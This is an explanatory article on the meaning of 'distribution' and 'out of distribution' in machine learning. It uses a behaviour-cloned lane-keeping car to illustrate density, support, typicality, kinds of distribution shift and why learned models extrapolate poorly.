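# What "Distribution" and "Out of Distribution" Mean in Machine Learning

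## What is a training distribution?

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of relying on rules written by hand. The program's *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which those examples come. Loosely, it is the pattern of inputs used in training, including how often each one occurred. Researchers call an input *out of distribution* when it is unlike that pattern, in one of several senses that people do not always distinguish. The idea applies to programs that label photographs or translate text. It applies differently to controllers, which steer or otherwise act on the world, because a controller's actions affect which inputs come next.

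Suppose engineers want a car that steers itself along a motorway lane. They put a camera and a logger in an ordinary car, and a careful driver takes it up and down the motorway. Several times a second, the logger records how far the car is from the centre of its lane and the steering angle the driver chose. The engineers then fit a program to the log so that, given the offset (in practice, the camera image), it outputs the angle this driver would have chosen. This procedure is called *behaviour cloning*. The driver is called the *demonstrator*, or in many papers the "expert".

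Because the driver is careful, the log contains thousands of small corrections near the centre of the lane and almost no examples of a car drifting over the line. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide starts to cross the line when it is 0.85 m off centre. How often the log records such moments depends on the distribution its data comes from.

### Distribution, density and support

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, or range of outcomes. For a coin, two numbers are enough. An offset can take any value in a continuous range, and the probability of any one exact value is zero, so *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses a *density*. This is a curve whose area over an interval is the probability that the offset falls in that interval. Because the offset is measured in metres, the height of the curve at a point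 is the probability per metre near that point.

Let the careful driver's offset follow a normal, bell-shaped curve centred on the middle of the lane, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. With $x$ in metres, the density is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{0.2\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

The density at the centre is about 2 per metre, so the driver spends about 2% of the time in a strip one centimetre wide there. The density falls to about 1/23 of its peak at 0.5 m from the centre and about 1/270,000 at 1 m.

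The figure of 0.2 m is realistic. *A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) combined nine studies in which 182 volunteers drove a 100 km highway circuit and were told to hold a steady position in the right-hand lane. When they were sober, the standard deviation of their lateral position averaged 19.6 cm. The normal shape is a convenience, and real drivers may well make large deviations more often than the curve implies, so the counts that follow are illustrations.

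The *support* of a distribution is the region in which it places any probability. A normal curve never touches zero, so its support is the whole line, including an offset of forty metres, which would put the car well off the road. A real driver's support is narrower, though nobody could say exactly where it ends. Support separates what can happen from what cannot, but it doesn't measure how often anything happens.

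To *sample* from a distribution is to draw a value at random, with the probabilities the distribution gives. A computer can do this with a function call, and a logger does it by measuring. Each line of the driver's log is a measured sample, and the finite collection of lines is the *training set*. The engineers have the training set but never the training distribution, which would take endless driving to determine exactly. Santana distinguishes the two in the definition of behaviour cloning. Ideally, one would minimise the average error over the demonstrator's distribution, but nobody can compute that, so the training procedure minimises the average error over the recorded pairs.

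The difference between the training distribution and the training set matters most at the edges. In a log of 10,000 independently recorded states, about 124 on average lie more than 0.5 m (two and a half standard deviations) from the centre. The expected number beyond 1 m (five standard deviations) is 0.006, so a log of this size has roughly one chance in 175 of containing any such state. An offset of 1 m is therefore inside the support of the training distribution but almost certainly absent from the training set.

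The records in a driving log are not really independent. Jongen and colleagues recorded position four times a second, so 10,000 records cover about 42 minutes, and a car that is 0.6 m off centre is still about 0.6 m off centre a quarter of a second later. This dependence doesn't change the average count of 124, but it means that those records come in runs. They may come from a few dozen wobbles or fewer, and one log can contain many more such records than another.

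### One distribution for training and testing

Most of the theory of machine learning assumes that the training examples, and the examples on which people later test or use the program, come independently from one and the same distribution. The usual abbreviation is i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the "identical" half as

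$$P^{tr}(X,Y) = P^{te}(X,Y)$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the correct output, and the superscripts stand for training and test. They separate the *true risk*, which is the expected error over the distribution, from the *empirical risk*, which is the average error over the $n$ examples at hand. When the assumption holds, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as $n$ grows.

Engineers usually test a program by setting some examples aside, fitting the program to the rest, and measuring its error on the held-out examples. Those examples played no part in the fitting, so the program's average error on them is a fair estimate of its true risk under the distribution that produced them, but not generally under other distributions.

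*Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, gives an invented example in which researchers pick 200 of a town's 31,000 residents at random and fit a formula to 160 of them, predicting weight from height, weekly exercise and calories. On the other 40, the formula is typically off by 10 pounds. That is a reasonable estimate of its error for the whole town, unless the sample happens to be unrepresentative, as can also happen in an opinion poll. The estimate doesn't extend to the people of Timbuktu. It is also a poor guide to the error for residents over seven feet tall, who are so few that the formula could be badly wrong about all of them without noticeably changing the average.

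In the notes, weight gain then comes into fashion, and the residents follow the formula by eating more and exercising less. They won't necessarily gain weight as predicted, because the researchers fitted it to people as they lived before, and the residents have changed the distribution by acting on the formula.

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, considers test examples in distribution if the process that generates them is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training examples. A translation program trained on United Nations documents is in distribution on new United Nations documents, but not on requests from the public, whose sentences are more colloquial or use some words at different rates. A self-driving car trained on data from certain cities has the same problem in other cities.

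Routine data cleaning can also make the training distribution differ from the data a model receives in use. Tamang and colleagues give the example of someone who compiles a set of handwritten characters and discards the illegible ones, although illegible characters occur in practice. Similarly, before calculating how much their volunteers weaved on the highway, Jongen and colleagues deleted data recorded during overtaking or traffic disturbances. That is sensible for measuring weaving, but a lane-keeping program trained on the same edited log would have no examples of overtaking, and held-out examples from that log could not reveal the gap.

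### States, actions and policies

A program that steers a car affects what it sees next, because steering slightly left puts the car slightly further left a moment later, whereas a program that labels photographs has no influence over which photograph comes next. Describing this influence takes a few more terms, and Santana gives their standard definitions.

A *state* is the situation of the controlled system at one moment. For the lane-keeping car, it includes the offset, heading and speed. An *action* is what the controller does in that state, here a steering angle. A controller's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may involve chance. A human driver has a policy in this sense too, though nobody can write it down. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. They usually involve chance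 as well, from sources such as wind or a worn road surface. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy from start to finish. The number of steps is the *horizon*, written $T$. At four steps a second, an hour's drive has a horizon of 14,400.

A toy version of the car puts these parts together. Let one step last a second. In each step the road pushes the car sideways by a random, normally distributed amount $w_t$ with a standard deviation of 0.17 m, and the driver takes out a fraction $k$ of whatever offset there was:

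$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + w_t$$

The spread of offsets grows until the pushes and the corrections balance, which happens when

$$\text{variance of } x = \frac{0.17^2}{1-(1-k)^2}$$

If a driver removes half the offset each second, the offset ends up with a standard deviation of about 0.2 m. If the driver removes only 6% of it each second, the standard deviation is about 0.5 m. The road, the car and the random pushes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the policy.

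### The state distribution of a policy

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the notation that much of the later literature uses. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at time $t$ if policy $\pi$ has been in control from the first step until then. The state distribution of the policy is the average of these over the horizon:

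$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

The state of the car at a random step of a random run is one draw from $d_\pi$. Averaging over steps loses the order of events, but $d_\pi$ is still enough to calculate the expected total cost of a run. If each state has an expected cost under the policy, that total is $T$ times the average cost under $d_\pi$.

The individual $d_\pi^t$ can differ considerably. If the sluggish driver in the toy example starts exactly on the centre line, the standard deviation of the offset is 0.17 m after one second, about 0.42 m after ten, and close to 0.5 m within a minute. That first minute has little effect on the state distribution over an hour, but a ten-second horizon falls entirely within it. A state distribution therefore depends on the policy, the starting point, the dynamics and the horizon.

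When the policy changes, the distribution changes too. Jongen and colleagues measured an example on real roads, where the same 182 volunteers also drove after drinking, with blood alcohol at or just below 0.5 g per litre. Their mean standard deviation rose from 19.6 to 22.1 cm. A small increase in the standard deviation of a normal curve can make values far from the mean much more common. The table gives the expected number of states, in 10,000, beyond two offsets for drivers whose positions follow a normal curve.

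| Driver | Standard deviation | Beyond 0.5 m | Beyond 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average volunteer, sober | 0.196 m | 107 | 0.003 |
| Careful driver of the example | 0.2 m | 124 | 0.006 |
| Average volunteer, after alcohol | 0.221 m | 237 | 0.06 |
| Clumsier policy | 0.5 m | 3,173 | 455 |

The clumsier policy passes 1 m about 455 times in 10,000, roughly 79,000 times as often as the careful driver, even though the two distributions have the same support. If the clumsier policy is the program the engineers fitted to the careful driver's log, it will regularly reach states that are missing from its training set.

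Ross and colleagues spell out why this breaks the usual assumption. Behaviour cloning minimises error under the demonstrator's state distribution, $d_{\pi^*}$ in their notation. What counts on the road is error under the learned policy's own distribution, and that depends on the very policy the engineers are still trying to choose. With complex or unknown dynamics nobody can calculate it in advance. The only way to sample from it is to let the policy drive. (The difference between the two distributions can also widen as small mistakes accumulate during a run.)

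### Held-out error for a car that drives itself

Held-out recordings of a careful driver therefore test a learned policy only in the states that driver reached. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company comma.ai, tests how much this matters for lane keeping. It compares one policy trained purely on recorded human driving with two trained on states they had reached themselves, in simulators built from such recordings. On 1,500 held-out segments of recorded driving, the policy trained on recordings had the lowest average error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. Each policy then steered in a separate simulator, starting slightly out of position, and had to settle into the lane to pass. The two trained in simulation each passed all 24 scenarios, while the one trained on recordings passed 5. The test simulator's graphics were new to all three,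 so unfamiliar images alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

Results at junctions are similar. NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, keeps its test recordings out of training. Yet *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) points out that every state in it is one that a human driver reached, or close to one. On NAVSIM's turns, four leading models produce successful plans 86–95% of the time. When the same four models drove through turns themselves in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 9–68% of the time, even under a more lenient rule. The turns and the scoring differ, so the size of the drop is only indicative. A narrower comparison uses one of the four models, garage, on turns in one simulator. Its planned path strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2–3% of the frames inside a junction when it planned from positions in the human drive, and on 12% when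 it planned from positions it had reached by itself.

Recorded tests can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores on recorded drives with scores from simulations in which the model drives. Distance from the human's path was a poor guide to driving quality. Across seven methods, the rank correlation between the two was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect, and the result was not statistically significant. NAVSIM's score, which checks each plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. Eight methods is a small sample, and a score can rank methods correctly while being much too optimistic about all of them. Still, recorded tests that check a plan's safety seem to predict how well a model drives much better than tests that measure the plan's similarity to the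 human's.

### Where training states come from

A controller's training states are those that some policy reached or that someone placed the system in. For behaviour cloning, the most common source is demonstrations. A person drives a vehicle or operates a robot by remote control, and the training distribution is the distribution of states that the person's policy visits. Santana notes that the demonstrator can also be a hand-written program or another trained policy.

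A system can also learn from its own trials. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to a reward signal. The distribution of states changes as the policy changes during training, so the training data are a mixture of what successive versions did, including the clumsy early ones. The thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) describes how the self-driving company Wayve trained a car this way to follow its lane on quiet country roads. A year after that training, Wayve turned to copying human drivers for dense city traffic. Goff and colleagues call learning by trial and error in the real world costly and impractical.

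Simulation removes the danger and lets engineers start a car a metre off centre as often as they want, but the training distribution then includes the simulator's quirks. One of the two simulators that Goff and colleagues built shifts recorded camera images to show the road from a new position. Larger shifts produce worse visual flaws, so displacements are typically kept below 4 m. Because the flaws varied with the displacement, the policy learned to infer the right correction from them, even though they don't appear on real roads. To prevent this, the researchers had to restrict how much information the image-processing part of the network could pass on.

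A training distribution includes how often each state occurs, as well as which states occur. The common phrase "the states encountered in training" is useful shorthand, but it leaves out the frequencies. They matter because training minimises an average in which each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The careful driver's log contains about 124 states more than 0.5 m from the centre, all of them "encountered in training". A program that chose the wrong action in every state that far from the centre, and the right action everywhere else, would still score about 98.8% on held-out recordings of the same driver.

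## When is an input out of distribution?

The careful driver's log almost certainly contains no examples of the car 1 m off centre. Whether that state is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the definition. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the field has no generally accepted precise definition and that authors often leave theirs implicit.

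At least six definitions of "out of distribution" are in use. The table applies each to three offsets. The reference is the careful driver's normal curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and a log of 10,000 states sampled independently from it.

| An input is OOD if | 0.1 m | 1 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) it came from a different distribution | depends who was driving | depends who was driving | depends who was driving |
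| (b) it lies outside the support | no | no | no |
| (c) its density is below a chosen level, here 0.01 per metre | no | yes | yes |
| (d) it is atypical of the distribution | no, if the tolerance is loose | yes, unless the tolerance is very loose | yes |
| (e) it lies outside the convex hull of the training points | no | almost certainly | yes |
| (f) this particular program is not competent there | depends on the program | depends on the program | depends on the program |

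### A different distribution

*Explanation Shift* (2023) formally states a standard definition in which a new dataset is OOD if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. This works for datasets, but applying it to a single offset requires knowing where the offset came from, which can't be determined from its value alone. The same reading of 0.1 m is in distribution if it came from the careful driver and OOD if it came from the clumsier policy, whose offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

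We can at least compare how well two candidates explain a reading by dividing one density by the other. At 0.1 m the careful driver's density is about 2.3 times the clumsier policy's, which is weak evidence for the careful driver. At 1 m the clumsier policy's density is about 14,500 times the careful driver's. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out that a test based on this *likelihood ratio* misses as few OOD inputs as any test can for a given rate of false alarms. But we have to specify the alternative to compute the ratio, and the result depends on which one we choose. If the other candidate is a very steady driver with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the careful driver's density at 1 m is about $10^{16}$ times the steady driver's.

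The definition is also very broad. The average sober volunteer has a standard deviation of 0.196 m and the careful driver has one of 0.2 m. Strictly, these are different distributions, so every state the volunteer reached would be OOD for a program trained on the careful driver. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise this "difference-in-distribution" definition and propose the narrower categories discussed below.

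### Outside the support

A normal curve never reaches zero, so no offset is OOD under definition (b), not even 40 m, where the density is about $10^{8{,}686}$ times smaller than at the peak. If the engineers had chosen a curve that stops at the edge of the road, 40 m would be OOD, even though that curve would fit the log equally well. Whether 40 m is OOD therefore depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

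*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, found no formal definition in earlier work, including the founding papers, and proposed one close to this idea. A distribution $Q$ is OOD with respect to $P$ if, for every share $\delta$ below 1, some region holds more than $\delta$ of $Q$'s probability and none of $P$'s. The paper's example is a picture of a car, labelled "car", compared with a dataset of animals. Oddly, no normal distribution is ever OOD with respect to another under this definition, because any region with zero probability under one has zero probability under all of them. The clumsier policy would therefore count as in distribution even though it regularly strays past 1 m.

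Defining OOD inputs as those outside the distribution's support can also be too strict. Photographs occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and a little camera noise probably moves an image out of that region. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, ask whether such an image is clearly OOD, and most people would say it isn't.

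### Density below a chosen level

A density threshold at least classifies the car 40 m away as OOD. With a threshold of 0.01 per metre, offsets beyond about 0.65 m are OOD, which includes about 11 in 10,000 of the careful driver's own states. A lower threshold would flag fewer of those states, but the distribution doesn't determine which threshold to choose.

A low density means that an input is rare, not that it came from a different distribution. Suppose a machine takes over and keeps the car near the centre, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Its states come from a different distribution, yet their average log density under the careful driver's curve is higher than that of the driver's own states. Zhang and Wischik make this point with a narrow bell curve inside a wide one. They accept density as a way to find outliers but reject it as a way to tell two distributions apart.

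The same thing seems to happen with images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a model that learned the density of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images.

Then there is the choice of coordinates. If $y$ is a new way of writing down the offset $x$, its density is

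$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, which doesn't change their order. A nonlinear transformation can change the order. Suppose the logger stores the cube root of the offset, $y = x^{1/3}$. The density is then multiplied by $dx/dy = 3y^2$. This factor is zero at the centre of the lane, so the density there falls from its maximum to zero. At 1 m the factor is 3, and the density is about 0.00002. The car 1 m off centre now has a higher density than the car in the middle, although the road, the driver and the information in the log are unchanged.

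Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how to construct such a switch to produce almost any ranking. For example, replacing each offset with its percentile among the driver's offsets makes the density the same everywhere, so no density threshold can separate usual offsets from unusual ones. Better estimates don't help, because the argument assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution. The paper also points out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution's probability. For the careful driver, one such region runs from 0.39 m left of centre to 0.39 m right of it, and another is everything except a 2.5 cm strip down the middle of the lane.

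Nobody would choose the second region, but that is because of what we know about driving. Engineers can defend metres as a coordinate because a collision depends on distance, while raw pixel values are much harder to defend. Le Lan and Dinh ask people who use density to state such assumptions.

### Atypical

If a loaded die shows six 58% of the time and each other face 8.4% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 rolls is all sixes. That sequence is about $10^{35}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 58 sixes. Yet anyone who saw 100 sixes would suspect a different die. The expected number of sixes is 58, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.58 \times 0.42} \approx 4.9$, so 100 sixes is 8.5 standard deviations above the mean.

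Only one sequence is all sixes, while about $6 \times 10^{57}$ sequences have exactly 58 sixes. Each of these is extremely unlikely, but together they have a probability of about 8%. A density threshold depends only on the probability of each individual sequence, so it would rate all sixes as the most normal outcome.

*Typicality* is an attempt to repair this. Nalisnick and colleagues use a definition from information theory, in which a sequence of $N$ draws is typical if

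$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n) \;-\; H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $-\log p$ measures how surprising a draw is, $H$ is the average surprise under the distribution (its entropy), and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. For the die, $H$ is 1.96 bits per roll. A sequence of all sixes averages 0.79 bits per roll, which makes it too *unsurprising* to be typical.

Similarly, when a single input of $d$ numbers follows a $d$-dimensional bell curve, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations away from it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so that distance is about 55 standard deviations. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a bell curve centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density but looks nothing like the samples.

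Typicality makes sense for a whole run of the lane-keeping car, because an hour at an offset of exactly zero would be suspicious even though zero is the most common offset. The definition works badly for a single offset. With the careful driver's standard deviation $\sigma$, the condition becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\,|1 - x^2/\sigma^2| \le \varepsilon$. The exact centre of the lane is then atypical if $\varepsilon$ is below one half, and for any larger $\varepsilon$, or one half itself, the rule is equivalent to a density threshold.

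A typicality test also misses some obvious oddities. A sequence with 58 sixes first and the 42 other results afterwards has exactly the same probability as a shuffled version, so it passes. Typicality, too, depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh show that every sequence is typical after the switch to percentiles. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns that typicality is hard to extend, with the same guarantees, beyond simple cases such as independent components.

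### Outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. On a line, it runs from the lowest point to the highest. In a log of 10,000 states, it would typically reach about 0.77 m on either side of the centre. People often call a prediction for an input inside the hull *interpolation* and one for an input outside it *extrapolation*, and many expect extrapolation to be less reliable. This definition requires only the training set, not a guess about the shape of the distribution's tails.

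However, the hull also includes gaps in the data. Suppose the careful driver uses two neighbouring lanes, with centres 3.5 m apart, and the engineers delete the lane changes from the log. A car straddling the line, halfway between the centres, is inside the hull even though the log contains nothing like it.

With inputs made of many numbers, the definition has the opposite problem and puts nearly every new input outside the hull. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in even one direction, and high-dimensional spaces have many directions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. As the dimension $d$ grows, a new point will almost certainly be outside the hull unless the training set has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points, which is about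 11 trillion at 100 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues then checked real images, using about a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network already trained on ImageNet converted each image into 512 numbers, called *features*, and the researchers looked at random selections of these features.

| Number of features | ImageNet test images inside the training hull |
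|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 30 | 1% |

An image outside the hull stays outside when features are added, so the share inside would be no higher with all 512 features than with 30. The share fell more slowly for handwritten digits. About 14% of them were still inside at 30 features, though this varied widely between selections. These test images come from the same collections as the training images, so they are the standard example of in-distribution data. If nearly all of them are outside the hull, being outside it is a poor guide to whether a classifier will perform well.

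Distance from the hull may still carry information. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classifiers must extrapolate, but describes the extent as significant yet limited.

### Outside the model's competence

People usually ask whether an input is OOD because they worry that a model will get it wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes asking directly whether the model's output is wrong. It defines a model's *scope* as the set of inputs for which its output is correct, and treats OOD as a stand-in for being outside that set.

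Whether an input is OOD can be a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images became OOD, but rejecting them all at the first step would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one. Errors on in-distribution inputs are more dangerous, and the network also got some of the unaltered images wrong. Similarly, a lane-keeping program might steer back correctly from 1 m off centre, by continuing the pattern it learned nearer the centre, and still make mistakes at 0.1 m.

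This definition has its own problems. Two programs fitted to the same log can have different scopes, so an input may be OOD for one and not for the other. Applying the definition also requires knowing the right answer and, for a steering angle, deciding how close is close enough. And if "out of distribution" means "where the model fails", then "models fail out of distribution" is true by definition and uninformative. It therefore seems better to use a separate term for inputs on which the model fails, as Guérin and colleagues do.

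Sinha and colleagues draw a similar distinction. *Distributional shift* means that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. It describes populations and suits questions about average error. *Functional uncertainty* is about whether a particular model's predictions can be trusted on individual inputs. This depends on the task; for a delivery drone, the relevant measure of competence might be how well it lands.

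Functional uncertainty can be high without any shift. Suppose 1,000 cars are each driven for an hour a day at four states a second, with offsets that follow the careful driver's distribution exactly. Together they will encounter about eight states beyond 1 m every day. A training set of 10,000 states from that same distribution almost certainly contains none, so a program trained on it may handle them badly. A shift can also be harmless. The machine that stays within a few centimetres of the centre has a very different state distribution, but it rarely goes anywhere the log doesn't cover thoroughly.

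### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and correct outputs $Y$ changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example for the lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A clumsier policy reaches large offsets more often, but the right correction at each offset is the same |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | The car moves to a road with more left-hand bends, which look like the old ones |
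| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | possibly $P(X)$ | A mechanic fits a different steering rack, and the same correction needs a larger turn of the wheel |
| New classes | the set of possible $Y$ | the known classes | A lorry has stopped in the lane and the car should brake, but the program outputs only steering angles |

Sinha and colleagues give robotics examples of the first three rows. A drone whose vision system was trained on daytime images flies at night (covariate shift). A pedestrian detector is deployed in a country with more pedestrians (label shift). A drone's motors wear out, so the model that predicts its motion becomes wrong (concept shift).

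Label shift can change the probability that an input belongs to a class, even though each class looks just as it did before. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) creates label shift by resampling film reviews so that 80% are positive. If a phrase occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, a review containing it is positive 67% of the time in an even mix and 89% of the time in the 80% mix.

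Research on OOD detection, which tries to flag unfamiliar inputs automatically, is mainly concerned with new classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the appearance of new classes *semantic shift*. Closely related research goes by other names, including novelty detection and open set recognition. In this line of work, a blurry photograph of a dog is still in distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, as Zhang and colleagues state explicitly. Guérin and colleagues, however, list blur and brightness changes among the standard ways to make OOD test data. Two papers can therefore both report success "on OOD data" after testing entirely different types of input.

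Sources also use the names of the shifts differently. In his university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) counts new classes as a possible form of covariate shift and defines label shift as a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(X)$ fixed. That can only happen if $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so it is concept shift in the table above.

Zhang and colleagues use different criteria for "near" and "far" OOD depending on the training data. For CIFAR-10, they judge by the content of the images, so photographs of other objects are near, and digits and textures are far. ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes make that judgement difficult, so for ImageNet they call a dataset near if it is hard for existing detectors.

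### Farquhar and Gal's four types

Farquhar and Gal sort OOD data into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, based on how the new distribution relates to the old one. Other researchers' datasets provide plausible examples of these types.

The brightened CIFAR-10 images come from a *transformed* distribution, because someone applied a known operation to the original data. The category needs a limit on the operations allowed, because otherwise it would include almost every distribution. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) cites a theorem of Brenier which implies that, under mild conditions, for any two distributions over lists of numbers, some transformation turns one into the other.

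A malware detector trained on Android apps collected in 2017 receives inputs from a *related* distribution when it is given apps from 2018 and 2019, as in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. The newer apps were not made by modifying the older ones, but the same kind of activity produced both sets.

A *complement* distribution covers what the training distribution leaves out. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on microscope images and on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. The classifiers had no label for either, and they assigned these images to many unrelated labels. This type of distribution is the hardest to sample fairly because "everything else" has no natural proportions. A classifier's results on rangoli are weak evidence of how it would treat X-rays.

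Researchers design a *synthetic* distribution to isolate one chosen shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a toy dataset generated by formulas in which one variable, representing the environment, sets the spread of the inputs. Changing that variable produces a shift of known size and kind. The types can overlap. *ICONIC-444* (2026), an image benchmark, shuffles the colour channels of in-distribution photographs and calls the results synthetic, though they would fit equally well under "transformed".

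### Making the term exact

To be exact, a speaker should first specify the reference, which might be the training distribution, the finite training set, or a list of conditions in which a vehicle is approved to operate. For a controller, the speaker should also specify whose state distribution is meant and over what horizon. For a language model, which learns in several stages from different data, the speaker should specify the stage. The speaker should also say what is being called out of distribution, since a single offset, an hour's driving, and a whole dataset need different definitions.

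A claim that an input is out of distribution also needs a measure of how unlike the distribution the input is, such as a density in stated coordinates with a stated threshold, or a class missing from a stated list. A claim about a shift should specify which part of the joint distribution has changed. A claim about competence must specify the model, the task and the size of error that matters.

The claim "a car 1 m off centre is out of distribution" might then become "an offset of 1 m has a density below 0.01 per metre in the careful driver's state distribution", which is true and can be checked with a calculator. It might instead become "the program fitted to this log steers the wrong way at an offset of 1 m". Checking that requires running the program.

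## Why are learned systems unreliable on unfamiliar inputs?

Training hardly constrains what the fitted program does 1 m off centre, so nobody can tell from the log alone what it will do there. A state that never occurs in the log does not contribute to the average error that training minimises, so training does not directly correct a bad steering angle in that state. The program still outputs an angle, which depends on the kind of function the engineers chose to fit and on how the fitting procedure works.

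### Many functions fit the same data

Suppose the correct output is $y = x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program can represent only straight lines. The line with the smallest average squared error has a slope equal to the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the average point (1/2, 1/3), which gives

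$$y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Between 0 and 1 this line is never wrong by more than 1/6. At $x = 3$ it predicts 2.83 instead of 9, an error 37 times as large as its worst error in the training interval.

A more flexible program could fit the curve properly, but flexibility brings a different problem. Let the training inputs be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $x^2$ fits them exactly, and so does

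$$x^2 + c\,x(x-0.1)(x-0.2)\cdots(x-1)$$

for any number $c$, because the added term is zero at every training input. With $c = 1$, the two functions differ by less than 0.00001 everywhere between 0 and 1, so held-out examples from that interval would hardly ever separate them. At $x = 3$ they differ by about 21,800. Other values of $c$ produce any prediction at $x = 3$ that we like.

Plausible functions that nearly agree over the training range can differ greatly outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares $x^2$ with the exponential $4^{x-1}$. At 10, one is 100 and the other is 262,144, yet the two curves are equal at 1 and 2 and never more than about 0.26 apart in between. The training outputs include noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about the size of that small gap. The paper's formula implies that with four such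 readings, no test can be right more than about 82% of the time for both curves. With a hundred readings, a good test would almost always succeed, but there are closer pairs of curves that a hundred readings can't separate.

An ordinary neural network may fail to follow the right curve on unfamiliar inputs even when its training data are enough to identify that curve. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on noisy readings of $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 1 and 2. Its average error was 1.2% in that range and 85% for $x$ between 2 and 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of $x$ and $y$ had an error of 3.2% in the outer range. The line fit well there because a power law is straight in those coordinates, and someone chose them before looking at the data.

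A network's building blocks also affect how it handles unfamiliar inputs, even if no one intends them to. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and all three fitted it almost perfectly. The networks differed only in their *activation function*, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input.

- ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of them consists of straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever. Beyond 3 it follows roughly $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$, where the right answer is 36.
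- Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so the network's output levels off too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- GELU units, common in language models, are a smoothed version of ReLU. At $x = 200$ that network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

The same property helps when the target function continues in straight lines beyond the training data. For example, a ReLU network trained on the absolute value $|x|$ extends it with almost no error, as long as the training data include the corner. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

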